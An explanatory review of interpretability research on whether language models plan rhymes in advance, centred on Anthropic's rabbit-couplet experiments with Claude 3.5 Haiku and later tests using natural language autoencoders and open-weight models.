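# "Planning in poems": Anthropic's rhyme-planning finding as evidence that language models plan ahead

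## Next-word prediction and how a plan could exist inside it

"Planning in Poems" is a short section of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The team looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They found that the model represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line that ends with it. People now cite the result in arguments over whether language models "just" predict the next word. The researchers had expected to find no plan because of how these models write and learn.

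### Two ways to reach a rhyme

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, or characters such as a line break. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model cannot change a word it has already written.

This makes rhyme awkward. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "light". The second line has to make sense and end on a rhyme such as "night", but the model commits to every earlier word in the line before it reaches the rhyme. The model could improvise, writing a plausible line and using cues of sound and theme to select a rhyme only at the last position. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes improvisation in roughly this way. Or the model could plan, settling on "night"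 or a few candidates at the line break and then writing a line that leads there.

Planning in this sense has two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and that representation causes the word to appear. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan implicit when it exists only in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token and layer. A plan that the model writes out as text is explicit.

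A finished poem is poor evidence of whether the model planned ahead. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post from the GPT-4 period, discusses a poem by the older GPT-3 in which "true" rhymes with a line ending "friends with you". The "with" looks like preparation for "you", since few other rhymes for "true" would follow it naturally. But in human verse, the line after one ending in "true" tends to contain words that often come before "you". A model that has learned this correlation can arrive at "you" without representing the word until the end. Researchers have to look at the activations to tell the two strategies apart.

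### Why training on the next token can reward preparation

In training, the model receives text that people wrote and pays a penalty, the loss, for each token according to how improbable it had rated that token. For a text x₁, x₂, …, the total is

L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

If the model gives "night" a probability of 0.25, the penalty at that position is 1.39; at 0.5, it is 0.69. Each penalty measures only how well the model predicted one token, not whether it planned ahead.

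The terms are still connected, because the attention layers in a transformer (the design behind these models) carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. When the model predicts the last word of a line, attention can use the activations computed at the line break several tokens earlier, so the penalty at the rhyme word depends partly on those activations. Training calculates how the total penalty would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. That calculation runs back through attention, so a bad guess at the rhyme word also changes what the model will compute at later line breaks.

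Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by pretending that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. With ℓⱼ for the expected penalty at position j, the training signal is

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, while the terms with j > i train it to compute information that helps later positions, even if that information doesn't improve its own prediction.

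Human poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes, so a model with a good idea of the coming rhyme will also predict the words before it better. A representation of "night" at the newline token could lower the penalty at many positions in the line, each time by improving the prediction of the next token. Backward planning is therefore compatible with an objective that scores one token at a time.

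A reward can exist without models responding to it. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for useful information appearing early. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the current token, which happens to help later too. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" models, in which the penalty at one position could not adjust the computations at earlier ones, and compared them with ordinarily trained models.

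They first built an artificial task that requires preparation. The model reads a stream of random numbers and must occasionally output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it makes the later sum easy. When the sum was required at only one position in a hundred, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.096 and myopic training reached 1.10, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. This shows that transformers can learn to prepare when a task requires it.

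The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, though pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. These losses are averages over short stretches of general text, so a skill that matters mainly at line breaks in verse would hardly change them.

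A feature can also appear early as a side effect of shared weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position may also run at others where it has no use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides the training signal for a feature into a direct part, a pre-cached part and a part that comes from shared weights. Finding a seemingly useless feature at a line break is therefore not enough to show that training put it there to help with the rhyme.

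### What people believed before March 2025

Most of the early evidence came from watching models fail. "Sparks of AGI", a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, praised GPT-4's intelligence but found it weak at planning. Cal Newport, in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, recounts how the team asked GPT-4 for a poem that made sense and whose last line was its first line with the words in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to finish with "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

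The test is a good one because the difficulty lies in the first line, which the writer has to choose with its reversal in mind. It is also far more demanding than a couplet, where many second lines would work and the poet has to keep only one word in mind. GPT-4's failure shows that it did not plan well enough for this task, though it may still have planned for easier ones. Newport drew the stronger conclusion that models of this kind can never truly plan, however large, because their architecture is "static and feedforward". A reader commented on the post that this is true only for a single token, since each output goes back in as input for the next step.

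*Anticipation in LLMs* argued more cautiously against the idea that language models plan ahead. GPT-4 reliably failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", apparently because it used "saw" as a verb without checking whether the remaining words could still form a sentence. In poems by GPT-3 and GPT-4, the second word of a rhyming pair tended to fit the theme or the sound worse than the first, as one would expect if the models chose it late. The post allowed that a model might still choose a pair of rhymes in advance, and treated this as much easier than anticipating a complete thought.

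The best-known argument that language models cannot plan in principle came from Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described language models as "n-gram models on steroids" and argued that what looks like planning is "approximate retrieval" of plans from the training data. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) added that a system which spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No fixed amount of computation can settle every such question, yet the model takes no longer on a hard one than on an easy one.

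They also had experimental support. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 block-stacking problems, but only 26 of 600 after the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, a change that makes no difference to conventional planning software. These scores are from models of that time and don't indicate how well current ones plan. The constant-time argument is not dated in the same way, but it bears only weakly on poetry. It rules out a general solver for problems of unbounded difficulty, whereas picking a word that rhymes with "light" is a small, bounded task. Maar and colleagues similarly reply that people also have limited planning abilities and still plan ahead when they speak. Moreover, Kambhampati used "planning" to mean assembling steps into a plan that can be executed even where its subgoals interfere with one another. A model could choose a rhyme in advance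 and still fail completely at that.

### Why a decoded word is not yet a plan

Earlier work had already found information about later tokens inside models. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this information a single hidden state, the activations at one token and one layer, contains in the open model GPT-J-6B. The researchers trained probes, which are simple models that read a piece of information out of activations. They also used a form of activation patching, in which they transplanted the hidden state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model went on to write "New York City".

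Their best method, which transplanted the state into a specially trained prompt, recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for guessing from common word pairs. Accuracy for the token after next was 95% where the model was most confident of its next token and 26% where it was least confident. Later tokens were therefore easiest to recover where the text was most predictable, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation at least as well as it fits planning.

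Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why predicting a model's future tokens with a probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model only ever output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activations, even though the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence that the representation makes the model produce both the target word and a context that suits it.

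Their example for the second requirement is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first requirement. But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the target did not influence the words leading up to it. Patching a state that leads to "New York" does not establish the second requirement either, because it does not show that the model chose "New" in order to reach "York".

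The usual causal test is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and watch what the model writes. To get the direction, Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add 1.5 times the difference at one token of a new poem. If the next line ends on an "-ain" rhyme, that token carried information that governs the ending. If the words before the rhyme also change to suit it, that is evidence of backward planning.

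### From activations to a diagram that can be tested

Subtraction works when the researcher already knows what to look for, but Anthropic's method is meant to find mechanisms nobody has specified in advance. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to imitate the model's MLP layers with more readable parts.

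These parts are features, patterns that tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Each feature takes the model's activations at one layer as input and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the CLT for reproducing the MLP outputs badly and for using many features at once. Because of the second penalty, only around a hundred of the 30 million features in the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active at any token. Researchers label a feature by examining the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes.

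For a single prompt, the team next draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and an arrow from one feature to another has the weight

A = (activation of the source feature) × (strength of its connection to the target)

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an output word back to what contributed to it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so an automatic step cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, which loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers also group related features by hand.

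The graph describes the CLT's imitation of the model, so it yields only hypotheses about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues test these by intervening in the original model. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They give most weight to changes in the model's output. Some internal effects, at layers before the point of intervention, must match the graph because of how the procedure works, so they are not evidence that the graph is correct.

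The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues report that when the largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model replaced that model's MLP layers, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add error nodes that supply whatever the CLT failed to reproduce. This makes the outputs agree exactly, but nobody can interpret an error node or trace where it came from. Even when the outputs agree, the mechanisms may differ. When the researchers disturbed both systems in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

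The method also takes attention patterns as given. A graph can show that information from the line break reached the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the line break. On some prompts, the missing explanation is the most important part. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traces the answer to the "B" in the question without showing how the model identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months later, partly addresses this by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

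These gaps make a positive result from the tool more informative than a negative one. If changing a feature at the line break changes the end of the line, the feature affects that ending, even if the graph around it is incomplete. When no plan appears, the model may still have one that the CLT has no feature for. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) lists such "CLT-invisible planning" among the possible explanations for its failure to find a plan in smaller models.

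## Anthropic's experiments on one couplet, March 2025 and May 2026

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know when "rabbit" entered the computation.

Anthropic's researchers expected the model to choose the rhyming word only at the end of the line. They thought one group of features would favour words that rhyme, another would favour words that fit the subject, and the two would add up to "rabbit". According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan.

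### The path from "it" to "rabbit"

The team traced an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". Many of the important features were on the newline token, before the start of the second line. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token. The candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features on the last token before the rhyme, which raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next word.

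The newline features seem to be "rabbit" features, which represent the word, rather than "say rabbit" features, which push the model to write it at once. Otherwise the second line would open with "rabbit". A feature for "green", which the researchers found on the newline of another poem and used in later tests, is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when it is misspelled. It looks like an ordinary feature for the word that the model also uses to store a rhyme for later.

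In the full graph, the newline contributes alongside features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". A late feature also lowers the probability of "rabbit" just before the model writes it, while raising the probability of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but are not sure.

Anthropic's researchers count the model's representing "habit" as well as "rabbit" as one sign of planning, because the model appears to weigh alternatives and not only to predict its own output. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that was merely uncertain how the line would end might also represent both words. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing whether changing the features changes the poem.

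### Steering at the newline and elsewhere

In the first tests, the researchers kept the second line unchanged up to its last word, altered features on the newline, and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the last word's probability.

They then steered against "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" at each token in turn, and recorded the probability of a different final word. Steering had an effect only at the newline.

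Part of this is expected, because the researchers had already seen that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, so there was no such activity to suppress at other tokens. Adding the "green" feature is more informative, since the researchers could do that at any token. If the feature simply made the word "green" more likely wherever it was added, it should have worked best near the end of the line, where the model is about to choose the word. Instead, it worked only at the newline, several tokens earlier, which suggests that later positions get the planned word from the newline.

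The sweep is harder to assess because the published account leaves out important numbers. *Planning or Improvisation?* points out that Lindsey and colleagues report no steering strength for it, no baseline probability, and no ratio to a baseline. An intervention that does nothing at one strength may work at another, so "only at the newline" could mean only at the newline at the strength they used. They do report a strength for a different experiment in their paper, where making the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms took six times the features' usual activation, which they call unnatural. The position sweep also comes from a single poem.

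### The words on the way to the rhyme

So far the tests concern forward planning. To look for backward planning, the team drew a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features on the newline were active in it and promoted a group of comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a".

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line as well as its ending. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* recounts that the model then ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The wording before the rhyme differs because hunger can be a habit but can only be like a rabbit, so a writer aiming for "rabbit" has to set up a comparison first. The Austin example lacked this kind of evidence.

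The researchers next let the model rewrite the entire second line under each intervention. They drew 500 samples per experiment, enough to estimate how often each final word appeared to within a few percentage points. The model restructured the line to end with the word they had steered it towards. Because every sample was a version of the same line, the results don't show how the model treats other poems.

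### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally finished with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

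Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word evidently overrode the rhyme. The model usually kept the sentence grammatical and found some way to make the word fit, though not always a good one. For example, it wrote the line "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

The paper prints eight of these lines as successes, four for each word. One of the "rabbit" lines ends "like a timid hare", and the paper does not explain whether such near misses count towards the 70% success rate. If they do, the rate for the exact word is below 70%. The hare line also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the string of letters. Three of the four "rabbit" lines, including this one, introduce the animal with "like a", and none of the "green" lines contains "like". This agrees with the graph for the carrot couplet, although the researchers chose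 which lines to print.

The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes one itself. In a footnote, the paper reports that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The CLT may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not always plan, and the paper does not establish which explanation is right. The announcement states without this qualification that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

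The case studies come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the researchers found the graphs satisfying. They present these cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts, and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect. The carrot couplet therefore supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often.

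Lindsey and colleagues also doubt that the mechanism generalizes far. The model seems to represent its alternatives by activating several word features at once. That works for a choice between "rabbit" and "habit", but a more complicated goal is unlikely to have its own feature, and they leave open how a model would represent such a goal.

### Turning an activation into English

Thirteen months later, another Anthropic team studied the same couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary prose, so researchers don't have to assemble a graph from thousands of features.

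A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a text of a few paragraphs, z. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training lowers the average squared distance between the two:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

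The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. The reasoning is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must carry much of the activation's information. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

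Nothing in L requires the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable largely because, before the reinforcement learning, the team trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where a passage breaks off. The verbalizer therefore already tends to write about what is likely to come next when the reinforcement learning begins. It is also a capable language model, so if it can infer from an activation that the text is a comic rhyme about a carrot, it may well produce "rabbit" even if the activation does not encode that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain.

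*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, reports an outside test showing that accuracy and reconstruction can be only loosely connected. In experiments with NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA that started from entirely implausible statements came to reconstruct activations nearly as well as those that started from plausible ones, even though 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible.

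### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

On the newline after "grab it", the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced five short paragraphs, all containing the word "rabbit". They describe a humorous verse that will probably end by revealing a greedy or hungry rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had planned the rhyme.

Much of the rest of the text is wrong. It gives the final token as "rabbit", a word still to come, when the line ends in "it". It also mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with rhymes, but the prompt contained neither. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, uses another phrase from the text, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of how NLAs can hallucinate.

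The researchers advise reading such texts for their themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They tested this on ordinary prose, where broad claims and repeated claims were true more often than specific or isolated ones. "Rabbit" does well by that standard. But they could check only claims about the input, which can be compared with the original text, so they could not tell whether the same rules hold for claims about what a model is computing.

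They therefore tested the plan by changing it. They edited the text at the newline, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one, which gave a direction Δ in the space of activations. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the newline, at one layer and no other token:

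h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added piece is half as long as the activation itself.

From that strength upwards, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One edited completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about 50%, without defining success, and report in an appendix that fewer than 80% of completions ended in one of these two words. Some completions became incoherent partway through. One continued "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note in brackets about an intended slightly humorous context.

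The result shows that information at the newline can influence how Opus 4.6 ends the line. It is weaker evidence of planning than the 2025 experiments for two reasons. First, "mouse" fits after "His hunger was like a" just as well as "rabbit" does, so the printed example gives the model no reason to alter the structure of the sentence, as "habit" did. Second, the word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the direction may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general. The researchers raise this second objection and answer it with an experiment on a different task. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's account of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not tell it to write an odd number. This is good evidence that an NLA edit can do more than make the words it contains more likely, but it doesn't establish that the mouse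 edit did so.

A stricter version of the test failed on Opus 4.6. When the researchers replaced the whole newline activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may preserve only part of it. The same replacement on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". The rerun is therefore stronger evidence for the newline finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it confirms without needing a CLT, than in Opus 4.6.

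### Whether Opus 4.6 already knew the poem

Another problem with using this couplet on a later model is that the model could have read the poem, and discussions of it, during training. Anthropic published the couplet, with the rabbit line, on 27 March 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have learned the couplet from the paper, since Anthropic released that model in October 2024.

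Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not address the possibility that Opus 4.6 had memorised the couplet. The unedited completion they print for Opus 4.6 is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the same line that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote. Memorisation would explain the match, but two models from the same company might also have the same most probable line without memorising it. If Opus 4.6 had memorised the couplet, "rabbit" at the newline could be the recalled ending of a familiar text rather than a rhyme the model selected. The steering results would hold either way, because they show only that the newline affects the ending. Running the same edit on couplets written after August 2025 would help distinguish recall from planning.

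## Tests on open-weight models in 2026

The Claude models' weights are private, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat these experiments on them and have instead looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models. An early study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025), gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the researchers found no sign that it had planned "habit".

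Under their strict criteria, a feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later word and subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to that word, and stops the word from appearing. No feature in the couplet met all these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last token, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

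Yet the same model met the criteria on some programming tasks. One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model began its code with "digits" so that it could sort them. When the researchers suppressed a "sort" feature, the model started differently and wrote code that failed the tests. A model can therefore plan in one task and improvise in another, and one couplet isn't enough to show whether small models plan their rhymes.

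### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the four authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. One of those two, Callum McDougall, also co-wrote the original Anthropic paper.

The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and tested them on the other 20, sampling 50 second lines for each. They steered at a single token at the end of the first line. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steered lines ended on the target rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended on the correct one. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering.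 When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers used a regeneration test to find out whether the earlier words in a line lead up to the rhyme. They took a second line the model had written, deleted its last word, and removed the first line, so that nothing showed which rhyme the line needed. Then they had the same model supply the last word again, without steering. For example, they gave it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it wrote "trick" or another "-ick" word. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, it should return to that rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other families turned up.

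All 23 models beat chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The steered result is more convincing because ordinary couplets can rhyme without planning. A first line about the night may produce a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending. Steering changes the target rhyme but not the first line, although the steering vector may still carry some of the subject matter that goes with a rhyme.

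Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But the plans they could manipulate were coarser than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they tried to steer between two words in the same rhyme family, "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

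Steering also worked at a different position than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it had worked only at the newline. It worked on the last word of the first line in every open-weight model, but had a clear effect at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when the researchers blocked its attention to either the newline or the last word alone, and failed only when they blocked both.

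### Qwen-3 looks back late in the line

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion in April. Ameisen works at Anthropic, and Hanna did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They count a model as planning only if it plans forward, towards a later word, and backward, by fitting the words that lead up to that word. They studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders and attribution graphs much like Anthropic's.

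The simplest task tests whether a model plans one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their usual strength corrected many failures.

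The largest of the five models chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Not knowing the answer doesn't explain such failures, because in a similar task about counting animals, small models computed the right number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Smaller models do prepare for the coming word, but too weakly to produce the right article reliably. Hanna and Ameisen found relevant features in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models they tested.

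The researchers collected 985 first lines for couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme for about 60% of them. The larger models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features there represent the sound of the rhyme, such as "-ayed". Attention carried this information into the second line, where it raised the probability of words like "laid".

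Interventions supported this account. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the line made most models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing those features reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets the models had previously rhymed correctly every time.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. The researchers tested this by deleting the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then having the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new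 rhyme about equally often with both, so they conclude that the models lack strong backward planning.

There were a few exceptions. Some graphs for the largest model contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But at best, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

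### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams tested Qwen3 at 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain their disagreement. Both found that altering the end of the first line changes the rhyme and some of the words before it. They disagree about whether those words help the model reach the rhyme, and they measured this differently.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the steering before the model supplies the last word, so only the rest of the second line can make the rhyme more likely. They count any rhyme rate above chance as evidence of planning. The test can therefore detect weak preparation, even if it appears only in the last two or three words. For example, "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light", however the line began.

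Hanna and Ameisen leave the steering on while the model supplies the last word. This pushes the model toward the new rhyme whichever line comes before it, which could hide a small contribution from the line. A large contribution would be harder to hide, because steering succeeded only about 40% of the time, leaving plenty of room for a well-prepared line to raise the success rate. Their steering may also have produced a weaker plan, because they selected sound features with a rule that they say misses many of the relevant ones, while an average difference between activations captures whatever distinguishes two rhyme families.

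Both results could be right if these models prepare for a rhyme weakly and over a short distance. The mechanism Maar and colleagues found in Gemma2 9B fits this explanation. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affected the output only near the end of the second line, much as in Qwen-3. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would test this explanation more directly.

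### Information at the newline that most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) of Stanford asked where in a model the information about the rhyme is located and whether the model uses it there. In May, they tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at a single token. In the larger models, probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models do not always carry information about distant words.

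For the causal test, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in the word ending the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one prompt into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the source prompt's word. The table gives the results of replacing one token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the newline |
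|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in this model, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the newline controlled it from around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the newline peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, while patching randomly chosen heads changed none.

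The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the peak layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers counted only the final rhyme. The experiment therefore locates the information that controls the rhyme, but it doesn't test backward planning. Ma and Rui add that the newline might influence the line only when someone inserts a foreign activation there.

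These results suggest that size alone does not determine whether a model uses rhyme information at the newline. Larger models within a family tend to rhyme better and to hold more of this information, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made almost no use of it. Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, is much smaller but responded to newline steering in the January study. Model family does not explain the difference either. Both open models known to use the information are Gemmas, but Gemma-3-12B does not use it. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma-3-27B does.

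### The smallest models and a corrected replication

In April, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a replication of Anthropic's planning-site result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Steering Gemma towards "around" worked at only one token, where it raised the word's probability from almost nothing to 0.457. But that token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the missing rhyme word, so the model had no line left to plan. According to a correction added in July, the experiment had reproduced an effect confined to one position, but that position was not the newline.

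Jacopin, of Cosmic AI in France, followed this in September with *Planning or Improvisation?*, a larger set of tests on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. This time some prompts stopped at the newline, so the model had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem. Injecting "around" into Gemma 2 2B at the newline made the line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out.", still ended on the poem's own rhyme. The injection strongly affected the next word but had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

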